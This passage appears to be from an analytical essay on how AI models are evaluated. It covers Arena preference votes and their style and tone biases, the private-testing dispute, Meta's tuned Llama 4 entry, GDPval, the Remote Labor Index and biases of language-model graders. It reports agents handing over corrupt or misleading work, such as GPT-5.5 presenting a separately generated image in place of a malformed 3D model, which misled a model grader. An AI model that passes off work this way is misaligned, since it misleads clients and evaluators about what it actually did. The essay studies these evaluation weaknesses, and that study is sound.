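| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53% |
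| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 ± 4 | 44,364 | 56% |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 1482 ± 5 | 34,708 | 56% |

A week later, IT之家 reported the same ratings for the top two, with Muse Wonder and a higher setting of Gemini 4 Neon tied at 1512.

The differences between the top models are small. Voters are expected to prefer the thirtieth-ranked model to the first in about 44 of every 100 votes, and the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap so much that their order is uncertain. Most users might never notice the lead of a model that takes first place.

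Scores are more spread out in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages than in its text ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led the web page ranking in the same week with 1824 points, 186 more than the thirtieth model, which means an expected win rate of 74% against that model. Differences between models may be easier to notice there than in text because voters can see at once whether a web page works. But the two rankings cover different sets of models, which could also explain the wider spread.

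### A vote has no right answer

A preference vote has no correct choice, so researchers cannot measure a voter's accuracy or sensitivity (d′). If 60% of voters prefer one answer, nobody can say that the other 40% were wrong. In an imitation game, by contrast, the experimenter knows which witness was human and can count the judge's mistakes.

Arena can still look for signs that people are not voting on quality. The *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters that Arena introduced in 2025. One removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Another removes conversations in which the user tries to identify the model, and these account for less than 4% of votes. A third limits how often the same popular prompt counts, and discards about 10% of votes. In May 2026 Arena also began to correct one group of votes in which users tended to favour the answer on the left.

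These measures catch careless or dishonest voting, but not an attentive voter who believes a false answer. Arena does not require voters to check facts, and people who ask a question because they don't know the answer are less likely to notice a confident mistake. Arena could measure how often this happens by planting pairs in which one answer contains a known error and counting how many voters choose the other. This would serve the same purpose as including ELIZA in an imitation test.

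The voters also choose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any population. Singh and colleagues think software developers are overrepresented. A released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions mentioning Star Trek but none mentioning Chaucer.

A score of 50% in a preference vote also means something different from the same score in an imitation test, where it means that judges did no better than guessing. Here it means that two models please voters equally, even though voters may see large differences between them. One model might give short, correct answers and the other long, friendly ones. The two models in Singh and colleagues' simulation would win equally often if about 43% of requests were of the first kind, though they would be good at very different things. Equal ratings also don't show whether either model is as good as a person, since no person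 wrote any of the answers.

### What voters favour

In August 2024, many users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low. *Does style matter?* (2024), a study by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the platform, found that style was part of the reason.

The researchers added each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry calculation. Each feature in effect gets its own rating, so a model no longer receives credit for wins that its longer answers can explain. For each feature, the calculation uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens therefore counts as hardly longer than one of 500 (20/1,020, or 0.02), while an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20 (20/60, or 0.33).

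Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. The adjustment changed some ranks a great deal, both overall and on prompts the platform classed as hard.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
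| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, owed much of their success to how they presented their answers. Any help the leading model got from presentation was too small to account for its first place.

The adjustment can also go too far. An answer to a reasoning problem may be longer because it works through the steps, and more accurate for the same reason. If so, the adjustment takes away credit that the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly. An experimenter could, for example, show some voters a long version of an answer and others a short version.

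Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted answers into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate equals a lead of 100 points, more than twice the gap between first and thirtieth place in November 2026. Neutral answers lost to every tone except "negative". They lost even to very negative answers, 46% to 54%, possibly because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and dislike being refused.

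Arena did not vary tone experimentally, so some of this advantage may come from cheerful answers also being better. The results are also only indirect evidence about flattery, because the "very positive" class included highly encouraging answers, and a chatbot can be encouraging without praising a bad idea. To measure flattery, researchers would need to compare answers that agree with a user's mistake to answers that correct it.

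### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed criticism of the platform comes from Singh and colleagues, who examined about 2 million votes cast between January 2024 and April 2025 on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model under code names, saw the scores in private and published only the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions this way and Google tested 10.

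Testing many versions of a model raises the published score partly through luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical versions, and each score has a margin of error of ±20 points, or a standard error of about 10. The highest of the 27 scores would be, on average, about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value. In the November 2026 ranking, 21 points separated first place from fifth.

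Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at the language model developer Cohere, tried a small version of this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the two scores is only noise, because their margins of error overlap. This is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. LMArena's better argument is that new users keep voting after a model's release, and their votes bring a lucky score back towards its true value. It estimates the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the highest of 50 scores for equally good models should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, and models with a few thousand votes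 now have standard errors of about 5 or 6 points.

Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect. Their simulation is hard to interpret because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena rightly points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had to assume.

Real differences between versions are the other source of advantage, and new votes do not remove it. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had performed about equally well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A developer who tests both can release the one voters prefer. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model.

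Developers also differ in how much elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, they have done. A developer who has tried 27 versions on Arena's voters has done far more of this work than one who has tried a single version, so a gap between their models' scores can reflect preparation as well as ability.

The two sides disagree about who could test multiple versions privately. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the platform has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Even with equal access, few university groups could afford to build 27 versions of a large model. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes in the ranking and LMArena earns money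 by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Unequal data

Developers also learn from the requests that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while models from Reka, a small company, took part in at most 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to have several of them.

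The data is useful to developers because users repeat prompts, so one month's prompts include some that will be used to test models the next month. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the platform. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not make the model better in general.

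LMArena objects that a language model judged these comparisons instead of human voters, and that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts rather than the live platform. The experiment therefore cannot show how many points a developer would gain on Arena, but it does show that training on Arena-style requests can double how often a model wins comparisons on such requests without improving its exam results.

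### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The version of Llama 4 Maverick it had entered in the ranking was labelled "Experimental" and was not the one people could download. Meta described the experimental version as optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had used the correct label, but had not explained that the result did not apply to the public model.

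The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The standard version later ranked 32nd. The platform wrote that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The experimental version also fell in rank when Arena adjusted for style, emojis and tone, so voters had preferred it partly for how it wrote. Meta had adapted the model's style to its judges, as Jones and Bergen did with their persona prompt. But Jones and Bergen published their prompt and also reported the results without it.

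### What the platform changed

In September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of its rules, also requires developers who show a model early to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can retest the model. Arena now lists the models it retires, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing although Arena had officially retired only 47.

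Singh and colleagues had also asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, for example three at a time, but Arena adopted neither. Developers can still test several versions anonymously, receive the scores and conversations in private, and withdraw the versions that do badly. The "preliminary" mark deals with lucky scores, but developers who try more versions still have an advantage.

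Developers can also prepare a model with a system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. The 30 April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed developers to choose this prompt, but the later version no longer mentions this. A clear rule would help readers of the ranking judge how much such instructions may have affected a score.

### Expert questions are not expert voters

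In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts. It selects them by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need, and 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for an older category of hard prompts. Arena says the expert prompts separate the models more sharply. It also sorts prompts by occupation, with rankings for fields such as law, medicine and mathematics.

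These rankings are based on selected questions, but the voters are not selected for their ability to judge the answers. Someone who asks a detailed question about drug interactions may be a pharmacist, who can spot a wrong answer, or a worried patient, who probably cannot. The sharper separation between the models' ratings is encouraging, because random votes would pull the ratings together, but it does not show that the voters judged correctly. Voters who were all impressed by the same confident style would also separate the models sharply.

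A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to specialists and ordinary users, without telling either group which models wrote them. If the specialists ranked the models differently, their reasons would show what the ordinary users had missed. The test would also need some questions with known answers, since specialists can share a preference for a certain style too.

### Whether people want human-like answers

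*HumT DumT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how human-like the tone of chatbot answers was in more than 400,000 examples from collections of user preferences and everyday use. People tended to prefer the less human-like answers, so preference votes and imitation tests might favour different models.

One reason participants gave in a smaller user study was that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative. They also found it misleading when a chatbot claimed an experience it could not have, as in "I can imagine that feeling". Cheng and colleagues then used preference training to make a model sound less human, and report that it performed as well as before.

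This seems to conflict with Arena's finding that voters like an enthusiastic tone. However, a cheerful tone is not the same as a human-sounding one, and the two studies used different data and measures. Together they suggest that people may enjoy a lively answer and still dislike a machine that pretends to have feelings.

The terse, poorly informed replies that helped GPT-4.5 win imitation games would probably do badly in a preference vote, because Arena's voters tend to choose longer and better organised answers. A developer would have to prepare the same model in nearly opposite ways for the two tests, so a high score in one is no reason to expect a high score in the other.

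### Where votes are the better measure

Preference votes cover a much wider range of useful tasks than imitation tests, in which judges have mostly made small talk. Arena's users submit their own requests, including programming problems, mathematics and documents to analyse, and write them in many languages. Singh and colleagues found that by January 2025, 43.5% of prompts were not in English. At the time of their study, the platform did not accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which limited the range of tasks.

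Votes are also easier to collect than imitation games. Each game takes a judge and a human witness at least five minutes, and both are usually paid. Arena's users vote without payment because they get two free answers to a question they wanted to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 alone had 84,188 votes by late November 2026, compared with 1,023 games in all of Jones and Bergen's study of five-minute games. With that many votes, Arena can measure small differences that an imitation experiment would miss, but more votes do not correct a bias that most voters share.

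The most important advantage of a preference ranking is that it is not capped at human performance. If a new model explains a proof better than every existing model, its rating can rise above theirs even if no person could explain the proof that well.

Preference votes are limited by what voters can recognise. If two models each give an amateur a convincing proof, one valid and one with a subtle error, the vote will depend on which is easier to read. This may be one reason the top 30 models in text have such similar scores. As models improve, more of their differences will lie in work that voters cannot check by reading it.

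In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line. Besides votes, the ranking uses signs of whether the work was useful, such as whether the user downloaded the resulting files, asked for another attempt or had to correct the model. Like votes, these signs depend on the user's judgment, because people may download a file without noticing a mistake in it.

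## Blind grading against human work, by experts and by models

In a blind expert comparison, a specialist sees unlabeled work by a model and by a professional on the same task and says which is better. Specialists are used because a lawyer should be able to judge a contract, or an architect a floor plan, when an ordinary voter may not. The method resembles a three-party test with a skilled judge, except that the judge examines finished work instead of asking questions, and picks the better work instead of trying to identify the human.

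### OpenAI's GDPval

The best-known evaluation of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including software developers, nurses and journalists. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, selected the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on computers. An occupation met the computer-work condition if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital.

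Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a finished document or spreadsheet. In one example from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote in Excel that follows World Health Organization standards. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

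OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for grading. Specialists in the relevant occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three specialists graded each attempt against the professional's work. This gave each model nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

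In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest of seven models. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Scores have since risen a great deal, as the table shows. The last four scores in the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

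| Model | Reported | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Later in 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Later in 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Later in 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Later in 2026 | 84.9% |

If these scores still depend on 220 tasks, the two points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are too few to show which is better.

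### What 50% means when the question is quality

The way ties are counted makes a large difference to these scores. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good, and graders call 20% of the pairs a tie. Each side wins 40%, so the model scores 60% for wins or ties. A model equal to the professionals would therefore score 50% plus half the share of ties, so Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was more than 2.4 points below equal quality.

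GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14%, and lost the other 26% to the professional. The standard GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, won 50% and tied 21%. The two models are 3 points apart when wins and ties are added together, at 74% and 71%. If a tie counts as half a win, they are 6.5 points apart, at 67% and 60.5%.

With ties split evenly, a score of 50% means that graders preferred the model's work as often as the professional's. They may still have been able to tell which was which, since an editor can recognise a chatbot's report by its punctuation and still judge it as good as the journalist's.

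Unlike in an imitation test, the human level is not a ceiling, because a model can score above 50% by doing better work than the professional. But the score becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Brand and Burnham point out that some tasks may leave little room to improve on the professional's work. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that strong models' work could eventually replace the professionals' as the standard of comparison. GDPval would then rank models against each other, as Arena does, but with specialists voting.

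### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, got a very different result in the same month as the GDPval paper. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them from the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's work. One asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

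This comparison is not blind. The evaluator knows which work is the freelancer's and uses it as the reference. The AI's work gets one of three grades:

1. It is not as good as the reference, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the reference does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It also exceeds the reference in overall quality.

Three people evaluate each piece of work and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3, so it corresponds roughly to GDPval's share of wins or ties.

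In 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. Many failures were obvious. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of the required 8-minute one, and others delivered corrupt or empty files. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

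The ranking on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page has no margins of error. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, so its true rate on projects of this kind could plausibly be from 12% to 21%.

A better set-up accounts for some of the increase. In 2025, agents in the researchers' own desktop environment had one hour per project by default, and no agent could spend more than $30. In 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more professional software, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second AI agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety reports that this review improved results, but it did not rerun the 2025 models with the new set-up, so it is unknown how much of the increase comes from the models themselves.

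### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6% of the Remote Labor Index projects. In both tests, people compared its work with a professional's, so the grading method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The main reason is probably that the kinds of work differ. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that produces text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, such as design, animation and architecture. Models have generally been weaker at such work than at text.

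Task selection widened this gap. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects. This makes sense for tracking progress on hard work, but the automation rate therefore underestimates the share of all freelance work that AI could do. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require proprietary software, unwritten knowledge of the job or communication with other people, so GDPval probably overestimates how well models would do in a whole occupation.

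Projects in the Remote Labor Index also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length is a poor explanation for the gap between the two benchmarks. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that they succeeded on long Remote Labor Index projects as often as on short ones, or slightly more often. A 3D animation takes a person many hours of small adjustments, while a musician can quickly transcribe a short piece of music, a task models still fail at.

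GDPval's instructions also contain nearly everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI acknowledges that a single attempt at each task does not show whether a model can build up context or improve its work over several drafts. The Remote Labor Index has the same limitation, though it is more realistic for freelancers, who often start with only a brief.

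Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks, and finds that AI improves steadily across many tasks at once instead of jumping ahead on a few. It includes only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, so the finding may not apply to animation or architecture.

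In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and the models had to gather the context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. This result cannot be compared with either of the other two figures, because it measures the share of criteria met rather than comparisons won, and a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be unusable.

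### How strong the human work was

Both evaluations compare the model with one professional's attempt at each task. GDPval's professionals passed an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. They sold samples of their past work to the researchers for $41 on average, and may have chosen ones that made them look good.

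Neither paper reports how a second professional would have done against the first. That comparison would provide a baseline, as the man–woman game did for Turing's imitation game. If a second freelancer's work counted as at least as good as the first's in only 60% of projects, an AI agent with an automation rate of 60% would be as good as a freelancer, although it would appear to fail on 40% of the work. A second professional's attempt would also show how much of a GDPval score reflects differences in taste.

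### Whether the grader knows which work is the machine's

Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from file names but did not change the style or content of the work. They warn that graders may still have recognised the models' work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

A grader who recognises the machine's work may mark it down out of dislike for AI, or may check it more closely for invented facts. Closer checking is not exactly unfair, because a careful client might do the same, but it means the professional's work gets less scrutiny. Recognition could also raise the machine's score if the grader expects little and is pleasantly surprised.

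The open comparison in the Remote Labor Index carries the same risks to a greater degree. Its evaluators learned the typical faults of AI work in training and could stop as soon as they found a serious one. They also had instructions to excuse any small omission by the AI that the freelancer had made too, which should offset some of the bias. Knowing who made a video hardly matters when it is seconds long instead of minutes, but the label can influence the verdict more as the AI's work approaches professional quality.

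An experimenter could measure this influence by giving graders the same pairs of work with different labels. One group would see the true labels, a second would see them reversed and a third would see none. Any difference in verdicts between the groups would show how many points of the score come from beliefs about AI.

### Which is better and which is human

A simpler addition would be to ask each grader which work is better and then which is the human's, in that order so that the guess about authorship doesn't influence the judgment of quality.

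A machine can fail as an imitator and still produce work as good as the professionals'. Suppose graders correctly identify the machine's work in 90 of 100 pairs and prefer it in 50. Its win rate as an imitator is then only 10%, but graders prefer its work as often as the professionals'. Zhao and colleagues' story answers came close to this, since all of them were correct but a classifier could usually pick out the human's.

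The reverse is possible too, since no client would pay for a report in the terse style that helped GPT-4.5 pass as human.

Asking graders both questions would also show whether they prefer the work they believe is human. If they do, they might be marking work down because they think a machine made it, or guessing that a machine made it because it is bad. Only the experiment with switched labels could separate the two explanations.

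### How far experts agree

To measure agreement on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give the same piece of work the scores H₁ and H₂, their agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Pairs of specialists agreed 71% of the time on average. Tossing coins would produce 50% agreement, so the specialists agreed much more often than chance but were far from unanimous.

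Other specialists re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, they thought its work was better than the professional's. In another 29% they called it bad or worse, including about 3% where using it would have been catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining half or so, the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Specialists did not recheck the comparisons that GPT-5 had won, though they would presumably have reversed some of those too. Random disagreement of this kind moves scores towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

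The 3% matters because a win rate counts every loss equally. A model that usually writes slightly better reports than a professional but occasionally recommends fraud could still have an excellent win rate.

Mazeika and colleagues report a much higher agreement of 94.4%, but nearly all the work they graded failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that evaluators agreed on which projects had succeeded.

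The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every piece of work that evaluators had passed, and two of them regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. With a sample this small, the true share of wrongly failed projects could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

The evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, while GDPval's specialists needed an hour or more. That was enough time to judge work with glaring errors. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as the AI's work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

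### Language models as graders

Each comparison takes a specialist more than an hour, so the 1,980 comparisons for each model take about 2,000 hours. Many evaluations therefore use a model grader, a language model that scores or ranks the work of other models.

In the most common procedure, the grader receives the request, the files, two pieces of work and instructions on what to look for, then chooses the better piece. In another, the grader checks a single piece of work against a rubric, a list of specific requirements. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, in which a model checks answers against a list of facts. They consider this reasonable because the facts are fairly objective. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for their projects but abandoned them because a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

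OpenAI built a grader for GDPval from GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with specialists'. They agreed 65.7% of the time, while specialists agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement. Specialists exceeded that by about 21 points and the grader by about 16, so the grader's agreement beyond chance was roughly a quarter lower. OpenAI left out 12 of the 220 tasks, mostly because the grader had no internet access or could not run the necessary software. It does not consider the grader a full substitute for specialists.

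### Order, length and a model's own work

**Order bias** is a tendency to prefer the work in a certain position, such as the first. Researchers detect it by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the grader picks whichever work comes first both times, its verdict depended on position. Suppose this happens in 20% of pairs and the grader is right in the rest. If the order is random, a model whose work is better in 80% of comparisons will then win 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. Random order removes the advantage of going first, but the bias still moves the score towards 50%.

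**Length bias** is a tendency to prefer longer work regardless of its content. Arena's voters also tended to choose longer answers, so a grader with this bias can agree with them just because both favor length. Researchers can test for the bias by adding repetition to an answer and checking whether the grader prefers the longer version to the original.

**Self-preference** is a grader's tendency to favour its own work or that of closely related models. OpenAI's grader agreed less with specialists about work by strong OpenAI models than about work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which models often favoured their own answers. Lower agreement alone does not show that the grader was too generous to OpenAI's models. To show that, researchers would have to compare the win rates it gave those models with the win rates the specialists gave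 them.

Using a grader from another company only partly solves the problem of self-preference. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, runs the public GDPval tasks on new models, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Earlier in the year it used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare the models' work, which removed any self-preference for OpenAI or Anthropic but not for Google. It compared the models only with each other, so its ratings did not measure how close any of them was to a professional.

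When a model reviews its own work before submitting it, as in the 2026 version of the Remote Labor Index, a similar model grading that work would probably miss the same faults the first model missed. Human evaluators avoid this problem, which is one more reason to keep them.

### How to validate a grader

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the human's and the AI's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier models was close to the human evaluators' rate. They then used the agent to evaluate two newer models.

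| Models | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Like the human evaluators, the grader rated both new models well above the older ones, but it overestimated their success rates by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a grader can track relative progress but cannot measure absolute ability. Even its relative scores were coarse, since it rated GPT-5.5 almost as high as Opus 4.8, although the human evaluators had passed a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's.

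One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a grader can misjudge work. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but operating 3D software is among the tasks today's agents do worst.

The failure also shows why a matching pass rate is weak validation. If human evaluators pass 3% of the projects, a grader could also pass 3% but choose entirely different ones. Researchers need to compare individual verdicts, count wrongly passed and wrongly failed work separately, and test the grader on tasks that weren't used to adjust it. They also need to repeat these checks for each new generation of models, because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

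The people who supply the verdicts for this check must have the expertise that the grader is supposed to replace. Suppose a grader agrees with ordinary voters on 80 of 100 pairs of medical answers, the voters agree with doctors on 60, and there are no ties. The grader could then agree with the doctors on anywhere from 40 to 80 pairs. It would agree on 80 if all 20 of its disagreements with the voters corrected their mistakes, and on 40 if all 20 were on pairs the voters had judged correctly. Even a grader that matched the voters on every pair would agree with the doctors on only 60.
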